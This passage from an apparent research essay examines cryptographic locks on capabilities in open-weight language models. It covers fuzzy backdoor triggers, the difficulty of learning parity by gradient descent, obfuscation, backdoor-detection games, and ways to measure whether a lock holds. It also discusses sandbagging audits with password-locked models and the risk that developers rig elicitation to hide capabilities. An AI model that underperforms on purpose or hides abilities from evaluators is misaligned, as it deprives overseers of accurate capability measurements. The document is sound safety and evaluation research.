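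An attacker also needs to know how an overlong message can change what the program does next, and how to get past the operating system's protections. A developer could put that knowledge in an encrypted module, but the public model could still do most of the reasoning involved in an attack. Removing that ability would make the model a worse programmer, and a lock isn't supposed to harm ordinary work.

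If a developer spent $50 million training a model to find flaws, and $49 million of that went to general programming ability, locking the rest would protect about $1 million worth of training. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's results suggest that general programming and flaw-finding overlap heavily. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than the specially trained Cyber version at turning browser flaws into exploits in the standard setting. But the general model may have seen plenty of security material in training, so the result doesn't show that programming skill alone was enough.

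### Evidence from filtered and localised training

Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual medical tokens out of the training data greatly reduced a model's medical capability. If that capability consisted almost entirely of general skills, the filtering would have made little difference, so much of what an unfiltered model knows about medicine must come from medical text.

Children's stories separated much less well. Roland and colleagues' model still scored 0.61 out of 1 on one type of story after the module for that type was removed. Subjects with their own facts and vocabulary seem easier to separate than skills that apply common methods to a new purpose.

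The evidence on rebuilding is also mixed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, which counts against the claim that rebuilding takes little training. But the attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so it doesn't show that a well-funded attacker would fail. Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model caught up on medical text after training on about 0.01% as much text as in its original training.

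None of these experiments measured skill at finding flaws. Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module, but they tested how well their model predicted text about the subject. The model had 800 million weights, and nobody would expect one that small to find new flaws in a browser. More capable models may also need fewer examples to learn a specialty, which would make $r$ fall as general models improve. So the argument is wrong about lists of secrets, plausible but untested for finding flaws, and only partly supported for biology, where an attacker needs both facts and general scientific ability.

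### The trigger that opens the lock

The other argument would apply even if a capability separated perfectly. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A secure trigger must be exact and impossible to guess.
2. Gradient training doesn't find functions that check for such a trigger.
3. Therefore, the triggers that models learn are inexact.

A lock should open only for its exact key, because every extra string that opens it makes guessing easier. Suppose a lock with a 128-bit key also opens for any string with up to 20 wrong bits. About $2^{77}$ strings then open it, so a random guess succeeds about once in $2^{51}$ tries. At a billion guesses a second, finding one takes 27 days on average, compared with more than $10^{21}$ years for the exact key.

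The lock is even weaker if a nearly correct guess produces a visible change, because the attacker can then improve the guess step by step. A secure trigger could tolerate a few errors if the accepted strings were still extremely rare and wrong guesses gave no hints, but requiring an exact match is the simplest way to ensure both.

### What gradient descent fails to learn

Cryptographic functions are hard for neural networks to learn. According to the cryptographer Adi Shamir, people have repeatedly tried to train networks on pairs of AES inputs and outputs. The networks can memorise the pairs but can't encrypt anything new, because a good cipher destroys the simple patterns that training relies on.

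Neural networks sometimes succeed against weaker ciphers. *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) reports training simple networks to imitate Hitag2, an old cipher used in car keys, but such networks could handle only ciphers weaker than three rounds of DES, which normally has 16. A review, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), finds that neural methods can detect statistical patterns in shortened ciphers, but that nobody has shown them to work on complete, properly designed ones. It also cites an evaluation of 4,509 samples across nine encryption methods, in which every model tested scored 0% on AES.

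If any efficient method could learn to predict AES from examples without the key, AES would be insecure, so these failures don't show a weakness specific to gradient descent. A function that another method learns easily would be a better test of gradient descent.

Parity is such a function. It reports whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd or even, and the learner doesn't know which positions count. If the first, third and fourth positions count, then 1011 has odd parity. Given somewhat more examples than the string has positions, a computer can find which positions count by solving linear equations with Gaussian elimination.

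Gradient descent does poorly here because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found the first and third positions but not the fourth is right half the time on random strings, no better than one that has found none. Small changes to the weights therefore barely affect the loss, and the gradient gives almost no indication of how to improve. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) reports experiments in which networks did no better than chance on strings of about 30 bits, although they were large enough to represent the right answer.

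*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Shamir here is the learning theorist Ohad Shamir, not the cryptographer. The classic theorems showed that any given method fails on some parity, but not whether it fails on a particular one. The new theorem covers every parity above a minimum size, including the one that counts all positions.

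To measure progress, they write each bit as $-1$ or $+1$. If $S$ is the set of positions that count, the parity $p_S(x)$ is the product of the bits in those positions. For a network $N_\theta$, the training objective is

$$F_S(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[N_\theta(x)\,p_S(x)\bigr].$$

A network that has learned nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores $-1$. A network with only $|S| + 1$ hidden neurons can be perfect. Yet gradient descent with random noise added at each step almost certainly ends with

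$$|F_S(\theta_T)| < e^{-|S|/18},$$

unless the number of steps $T$, or another setting such as the network's width, is exponentially large in $|S|$. Take a parity over all 2,048 bits of a string and a network of 2,049 hidden neurons, with starting weights and noise of standard deviation 1. After 100,000 steps, the theorem puts the score within $10^{-49}$ of zero.

Ordinary training doesn't add noise in this way. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) therefore studies plain stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights after each example. It shows that two-layer networks trained this way fail to learn periodic functions, which are smooth relatives of parity, because the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs. The useful part of each update is so small compared with the variation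 between examples that the weights move almost at random.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the concern to families of almost independent functions, where knowing one function reveals little about another. It mentions learning with errors, the problem behind lockable obfuscation, as a case where this matters.

However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities if someone carefully constructs the network and its starting weights. As Shoshani and Shamir explain, such a network can behave like a general-purpose computer and carry out Gaussian elimination. The difficulty applies to ordinary networks that start from random weights.

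Unlike a parity, a check for a fixed phrase is easy to learn by gradient descent, as the password-locked models showed. But a model probably can't learn from examples a check that also hides the phrase, because it would have to compute something like a hash or a signature verification. The hardness results therefore help explain why trained triggers aren't cryptographically secure, but they don't prove that these triggers must accept wrong strings.

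### Trained triggers that accept the wrong string

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) examines models that respond to a trigger with behaviour chosen by an attacker. It describes trained triggers as "fuzzy", meaning that partial or corrupted versions often work too. If the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, for example, the first few letters of the word might be enough. In some models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor.

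This would weaken a lock such as SudoLM, whose key is ten random tokens. How much depends on how fuzzy the trigger is. If any one of the ten tokens were enough, an attacker could try the whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in nine hours at one prompt a second. If the lock needed five correct tokens, there would still be about $3 \times 10^{22}$ combinations to try.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for several ways of planting backdoors. Moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt hardly changed the response, and alternative words that weren't used as triggers in training also produced the harmful behaviour.

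People who plant backdoors have little reason to make the triggers exact, so a developer who wanted an exact trigger might do better. The developer could train the model to reject near misses, much as Greenblatt and colleagues trained theirs to ignore wrong passwords. About 320,000 strings differ from a ten-token key in one token, and a developer could test them all, but about 46 billion differ in two. Testing can show that a trained trigger is fairly exact, but it can't provide the guarantee that comes with a hash.

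A model may also memorise its trigger. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The company built a scanner based on this finding and tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss others. It would probably have more difficulty detecting a lock that opens a broad skill such as virology than a backdoor that always produces one sentence.

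*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. A trigger based on meaning may therefore be hard to extract by sampling, but it would make a poor key because many different prompts express the same meaning and a user could enter one by accident.

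### Building the check by hand

A developer can write a signature verifier directly into the weights instead of training the model to check for the trigger. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues then rule out any efficient search for a prompt that passes the check. This answers the argument about triggers, at least where the arithmetic is exact.

The verifier leaves the capability unprotected because it has to pass its result to the learned part of the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives an idea of what happens there in a harmless case, where models with one billion and eight billion weights continued English prompts in French or German after a fixed trigger. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features, to trace how the trigger took effect.

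Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the response. Others did control it, since removing them suppressed the language switch, and some features could make the model switch languages without any trigger. The models had learned both the check and the response, so the study doesn't test a hand-built verifier. But replacing the detecting features with a verifier wouldn't by itself protect the features that control the response, which anyone who has the weights can change directly.

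Extending the cryptography to the capability itself is much harder. As Bogdanov and colleagues note, cryptographic systems are rigid, and a small change can destroy their security. They rely on exact operations in structures such as finite groups, which are hard to express in neural networks. A language model's skills come from billions of approximate adjustments, and nobody knows how to write advanced virology as a list of exact rules. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues built, a cryptographic first layer coexists with layers that learn normally, but it doesn't protect anything those later layers learn.

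A developer can still put a learned module in a digital locker, but how much this helps depends on how easily an attacker can rebuild the module's contents.

### Obfuscating the whole network

One might object that the contrast between networks and programs is false. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits and each prompt as a limited number of tokens, so a language model is a very large logic circuit. Indistinguishability obfuscation works on circuits whether a person or a training run produced them.

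In principle, the developer could lock a learned capability by combining the complete model $A$, the public model $B$ and a key check in one circuit, then obfuscating all of it. By the same reasoning as for `takeover`, nobody without the key could tell the result from an obfuscated circuit of the same size that contained only $B$. An efficient way to extract $A$'s extra capability would also distinguish the two circuits, so none could exist. An attacker couldn't delete the key check because they couldn't find it.

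This refutes the premise that cryptography protects only what is missing. It doesn't refute the other two premises, since an attacker could still rebuild the capability from another public model or from a new model trained on $B$'s answers. The obfuscated file would also lack most of the advantages of open weights, because scientists couldn't inspect its internal workings and users couldn't fine-tune it in the normal way.

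Obfuscating a whole language model takes too much computation to be feasible for now. A model with eight billion weights performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more than a thousand logic gates, so the circuit for one token would need around ten trillion gates. A 1,000-token prompt contains about 15,000 bits, while the Machina iO project's roadmap sets a target of at least 64 input bits. Bogdanov and colleagues describe obfuscation-based network constructions as "far from practical".

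### A game about detecting triggers

Obfuscation could hide a trigger that ordinary training might leave exposed. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center study a related boundary, between triggers that can be detected and those that cannot. They were concerned that an AI system might cooperate only while subtle cues indicated that it was in training. They treat this as a kind of backdoor and ask whether a monitor could notice the trigger when it appears.

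They define a game between an attacker and a defender in which every function outputs 0 or 1 and comes from a known class $\mathcal{F}$.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
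4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can sample ordinary inputs. For a lock, $f$ corresponds to the public behaviour, $f^*$ to the locked model and $x^*$ to a prompt that contains the key.

The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$. Otherwise, if the class consisted of point functions, the attacker could let $f$ return 1 only on $x^*$ and let $f^*$ return 1 only on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a point function and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

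With unlimited computing, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The highest confidence with which a defender can win is

$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta\bigl(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If ordinary prompts carry a random 128-bit string where the key would go, $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-128}$. Even with a VC dimension of $10^{20}$, the product is about $3 \times 10^{-19}$, so the defender would almost always win.

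The winning strategy uses learning:

1. Draw random inputs and record the answers of the function received.
2. Train a fresh function on these examples.
3. Compare the two functions on the suspicious input.
4. Repeat with new examples, and report a trigger if most of the fresh functions disagree with the original answer.

Because $f^*$ differs from $f$ on so few inputs, a suitably small set of examples will probably include none of those inputs. The fresh function learned from those examples then approximates $f$, even if the defender received $f^*$. On the trigger, it gives the same answer as $f$, which is the opposite of $f^*$'s answer, and this disagreement exposes the trigger.

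The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. But some classes of functions are efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can use random examples to find a function that is very probably right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that detection is also fast for those classes.

Detecting a backdoor doesn't always require learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at a leaf. If the inputs are uniformly random, each further test halves the share of inputs that reach a leaf, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf. The defender can flag inputs that reach unusually deep leaves. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar methods that examine how a network arrives at an answer, but they give an example in which looking for rarely active parts wouldn't find the backdoor. Two logical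 formulas disagree on only one input, yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast method works for general circuits. The proof takes a keyed function whose answers look like coin flips and obfuscates its code to get $f$. Once the attacker knows $x^*$, they remove from the key the information needed to compute the answer at $x^*$, write the opposite answer into the program, and obfuscate it again to get $f^*$.

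The defender can't notice the change because it can be made in two steps, neither of which is detectable. The first produces an intermediate program with the correct answer written in. This program behaves exactly like $f$, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The second replaces the correct answer with the opposite one, and the defender can't detect this because either answer looks like a coin flip to someone without the missing part of the key. The learning strategy also fails, since no efficient learner can predict such a function from examples.

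These theorems are about detecting triggers, not extracting capabilities. The defender in the game receives the trigger, while someone trying to break a lock doesn't have it and wants the behaviour behind it. The fresh functions wouldn't help someone breaking a lock, because those functions imitate the public behaviour. An undetectable trigger also doesn't make a capability inert. In the circuit proof, the hidden behaviour is a single changed bit. The results matter more to a company that runs a locked model and wants to notice when someone uses a stolen key.

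Nobody knows which side of the boundary large trained networks fall on. Neural networks can implement any circuit of limited size, so the class of all neural networks includes obfuscated ones. Training produces only some of these networks, and no one can describe precisely which. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. They leave the question open even for circuits of logarithmic depth, a much more restricted class. They also note that training records might expose a trigger hidden in the finished model, just as the complete original key would in their proof.

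## How to tell whether a lock holds

No proof settles whether a skill inside a large trained network is inert, so anyone who wants to know has to measure it. The definition of inertness compares two costs, and dividing one by the other gives a measure. Let $c_A(M, s)$ be the cost from that definition, with the stated level now a score $s$ on a test. For the locked model $M_L$ and the never-trained comparison $M_0$, the cost ratio is

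$$R_A(s) = \frac{c_A(M_L, s)}{c_A(M_0, s)}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that an attacker needs about as much effort to teach the skill to the locked model as to a model that never learned it. A ratio of 0.01 means that the locked model takes a hundredth of the effort, and a ratio above 1 means that it takes more.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer locks a model's ability to answer virology questions. The unlocked model scores 80% on a test, a model never trained on virology scores 30%, and the locked model scores 31% without the key. Locking has removed 49 of the 50 points between the first two models, so from this test alone the developer could conclude that the lock works.

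The developer then fine-tunes both models on the same 100 correct answers. The locked model rises to 74% and the never-trained one to 38%. The never-trained model gained eight points because a hundred answers can teach a little virology. The locked model gained 43 points from the same training, so most of its gain must have come from knowledge already in its weights. The first comparison missed that knowledge because it tested the models without retraining them.

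If the lock had held, the locked model would also have scored about 38% after 100 answers, and it would have kept improving at the never-trained model's pace:

| Correct answers used for training | Never-trained model | Locked model if the lock fails | Locked model if the lock holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| 100 | 38% | 74% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 55% | 78% | 54% |
| 20,000 | 74% | 80% | 74% |

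An attacker needs 20,000 answers to bring the never-trained model to 74%, but only 100 with the failed lock, so the ratio is 0.005. With the lock that holds, the ratio is 1. If each answer costs $50 to write, the attacker pays $5,000 to break the failed lock instead of $1 million.

Small differences between the two models' scores may be due to chance. When scores are around 38%, a three-point gap could easily be noise on a test of 1,000 questions. A ten-point gap could also be noise on a test of 100 questions, so a short test can miss a real head start.

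The developer should also report how many answers each model needed, along with the ratio. If the never-trained model needed only 20 answers to reach 74%, a locked model with a ratio of 1 would also need only 20. The lock would not protect the public, even though the locked model was no easier to train than the never-trained one.

### What a fair test includes

A fair test of a lock needs at least:

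- a comparison model with the same design and training as the locked one, except that it never saw the locked material
- a general skill as well as isolated facts, since facts that nobody can guess expose a leak clearly, but only a skill can show whether the locked weights shorten learning
- several fine-tuning budgets, from a handful of examples to more than the never-trained model needs, because a head start may not show after ten examples and may have vanished after a million
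- partial and nearly correct keys, including ones chosen by someone trying to work out the rest, with a measure such as the model's loss that can reveal gradual progress
- ordinary performance before and after locking, especially in neighbouring subjects.

The last item matters because damage tends to occur in subjects closely related to the locked one. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of the training data, their largest model did slightly worse on biology questions but no worse on other sciences or the humanities.

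Unlearning researchers already compare their models with ones that never saw the unwanted data. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) calls a model retrained without that data the "gold model" and notes that it is a common benchmark. The paper compares the unlearned model's outputs with the gold model's, since very different weights can produce similar behaviour, and then tries privacy attacks on the unlearned model. A test of a lock must also compare the models after further training, because a model can match the gold model's answers and still relearn much faster, as the experiment with Korean showed.

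Rathi and Radford measured costs of the right kind when they retrained their largest models to an unfiltered model's level on medical papers. Before retraining, the model that had undergone RMU was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so it looked the most ignorant. It then caught up on the fewest tokens. If each filtered model in turn serves as the never-trained comparison, the RMU model's cost ratio is:

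| Comparison model | Cost ratio of the RMU model |
|---|---|
| Trained without documents flagged as medical | 0.67 |
| Read medical tokens but never trained to predict them | 0.33 |
| Trained with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker | 0.08 |

The same unlearned model looks moderately weak or very weak depending on which model it is compared with. A filter that removes whole documents leaves medical passages in the others, so a comparison model trained on those still learns some medicine. The lock looks better the more medicine the comparison model has learned.

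Two other choices in this experiment are worth copying. For each model, Rathi and Radford used the learning rate (the size of each training step) that reached the target soonest. A single rate for all the models might have suited one and made another look resistant. They also tested their largest models on exam questions and written answers, because one of their filters acts directly on how well a model predicts medical text, and a score based only on that prediction would have favoured that filter.

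Model size also matters, because the RMU model's disadvantage grew as the models got larger. A ratio measured on a small model may therefore overstate the strength of a lock meant for a large one. El Feghali and colleagues did include never-trained comparisons and partial keys, but only for invented facts in a small model.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

The ratio depends on the least effort any attack would need to open the lock, but a tester can only measure the attacks they tried. The measured effort is therefore an upper limit, and a better attack could later lower it. This makes a low ratio stronger evidence that the lock fails than a high ratio is that it holds, provided the tester tried equally hard to teach the never-trained model.

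*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows how a weak attack can mislead. The researchers retrained two password-locked models to comply with harmful requests, a method that had recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies. Neither model got better at the tasks on which it was hiding its ability, whatever settings the researchers used. Training on a single correct demonstration unlocked both models, so a team that tried only the first attack would have wrongly concluded that both locks held.

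A lock on published weights also has to withstand methods invented after its release. Roger and Greenblatt argue that, because nobody can take published weights back, a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to estimate what it could do with the best supporting software that people or AI systems will build over several years. The same applies to future retraining methods, which nobody can test in advance.

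### When the key gets out

All of these tests assume an attacker without the key. Someone who has it doesn't need to attack the weights at all. The earlier limit on an attacker's cost was the smaller of $b$, the cost of breaking the key, and $r$, the cost of rebuilding the capability. If $t$ is the cost of getting the key from someone who holds it, the limit for an attacker who can do that becomes

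$$\min(b, r, t).$$

A longer key raises $b$ and does nothing for $t$, which may be the price of a bribe or a well-written phishing e-mail.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of keyholders. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 keyholders, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 10%. With 500, it is over 99%. If every legitimate virologist in the world had the key and the same 1% chance of leaking it, a leak would be almost certain in the first year.

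An authorised user can also defeat the lock without sharing the key, by copying the unlocked model or keeping it after their authorisation ends. With AdaLoc, for example, restoring the missing weights produces an ordinary working model. Wang and colleagues assume that trusted hardware stores and releases the keys, and they don't analyse attacks on that hardware. They also point out that such hardware protects the place where a model runs, and a working copy may leave that place once the owner distributes the model.

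Changing the key can't protect copies of the weights that are already public, because those copies still accept the old key. SudoLM's fixed key has this limitation. A new key only keeps a thief or former user out of the next model the developer publishes. Using separate keys for separate modules limits the damage, since a leaked virology key wouldn't decrypt a cybersecurity module.

AdaLoc's updates are convenient, but they leave the network outside the key unchanged, so someone with an old key could put its values into the newest locked file and get the earlier model back.

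### Auditors without the key

Before releasing a model, developers and outside bodies test it for dangerous capabilities, and the results help decide which safeguards it needs. An auditor without the key who tested the locked model in the invented example would see a score of 31% and might conclude that it knows almost no virology. The auditor would then approve safeguards that are too weak if the lock can fail or the key can leak.

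An auditor may overestimate a lock even when the developer has announced it openly and nobody intends to mislead. But a dishonest developer could use the same technique to get a dangerous model through its tests. Roger and Greenblatt warn that their success in retraining password-locked models gives little reassurance against this, because a company that wanted to hide a capability "could probably rig fine-tuning elicitation". For instance, if auditors can retrain the model only through the company's own service, the company controls which model they get back.

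Better detection would help auditors but would also weaken locks. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), a study of how deliberate underperformance works inside models trained to show it, acknowledges in its ethics statement that its account "cuts both ways". Any method that lets an auditor recover a locked ability without the key would also work for anyone else who has the weights. If the capability is truly inert, an auditor has no easy way to recover it. A developer therefore can't expect auditors to measure a locked capability without the key if the lock is meant to resist everyone who lacks it.

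### The auditing games

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which describes a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to find the ones that were underperforming. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on nearly every task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, and the third was a small model padded with idle layers to look bigger.

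In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy.

Cedar was hard to catch because its wrong answers resembled the smaller model's genuine mistakes. In a practice round, the red team had trained one model on answers written under instructions to do badly, and that model sometimes made obviously intentional errors. Probes trained to recognise deception from activations responded to Cedar on many tasks, but they also responded to harmless habits in other models, so the blue team didn't rely on them.

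For the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task now exposed Cedar. According to analysis after the game, it would have exposed Oak too, but the team had no time to train on the hacking exercises. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

Training was more reliable at removing underperformance than at detecting it, because benign models sometimes improved too. One gained ten points on difficult science questions. At tic-tac-toe, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score, since the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning game. The size of the gain was misleading even when a model did have a hidden capability. A demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised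 it by only 13. Without a never-trained copy of the model, an auditor can't tell how much of a gain is recovered ability and how much is new learning.

Oak also provides evidence on whether training on unlocked material can open a lock, which the earlier password experiments didn't settle. When the researchers trained Oak on general reasoning problems, which the red team hadn't locked, its hacking score didn't improve. Cedar, by contrast, was locked on almost every task, and it improved on many after a demonstration of just one. An auditor who wants to uncover a narrow lock may therefore have to guess which subject it covers.

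The study used only ten models, including those in the practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. It recommends that, for now, developers train models on correct demonstrations of the tested tasks before relying on the scores. This training removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance, but it requires someone who can write a correct demonstration.

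### Other signs of hidden ability

Later work has not produced a dependable detector. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* cites findings that probes behave differently from one model to another and generalise poorly between kinds of deception.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), by Jon-Paul Cacioli, tries a method that needs only the model's answers. Clinical psychologists use it to identify patients who exaggerate a memory problem. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Guessing produces a score of 10 or less about once in 7,000 tests, so a person who scores 10 probably recognised many correct answers and avoided them.

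Small language models that Cacioli instructed to underperform favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread, which looks like ignorance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) tries to use this habit as a warning sign by shuffling the options, but cautions against relying on it alone without further validation. Both studies concern models told to do badly, and a locked model trained to copy a weaker model's answers, as Cedar was, may not have this habit.

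### Whether evaluators should have the key

To prove that a model was underperforming in the auditing game, the red team had to show that the key, a password, raised its score by at least ten points on some task. There was no equivalent way to prove that a benign model had really lost an ability, so the rules barred benign models from scoring more than five points below the originals. Someone evaluating a locked release can likewise use the key to establish that a capability is present and measure it, but a low score without the key doesn't establish that the capability is absent.

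The keyed score also shows what someone who stole the key would get, so it is the score to use when deciding how carefully to vet users and guard the key. It gives the evaluator a ceiling for judging attacks. If the model scores 80% with the key and 74% after retraining without it, the attack has recovered nearly all of the locked capability.

An auditor who has one key can't be sure there are no others. El Feghali and colleagues built a model with three keys. An auditor given only the first would have measured the model's German and might never have suspected that it also had locked Turkish and Spanish. Evaluators would therefore also want the training records, which might show what the developer taught the model and when.

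However, each evaluator with a key is one more person who can lose it, and an evaluator who has both the key and the weights has the dangerous capability. An organisation that tests models from several developers might hold several keys, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

As a compromise, the developer could keep the key and the unlocked model on its premises and let evaluators work there. The evaluators could check that they are testing the model the public will get by comparing a hash of its weights file with a hash of the released file. They would need to control the machine during the tests, or the developer could still substitute another model. They would also need permission to retrain the locked model there, because reading transcripts and trying prompts were not enough to find Cedar.
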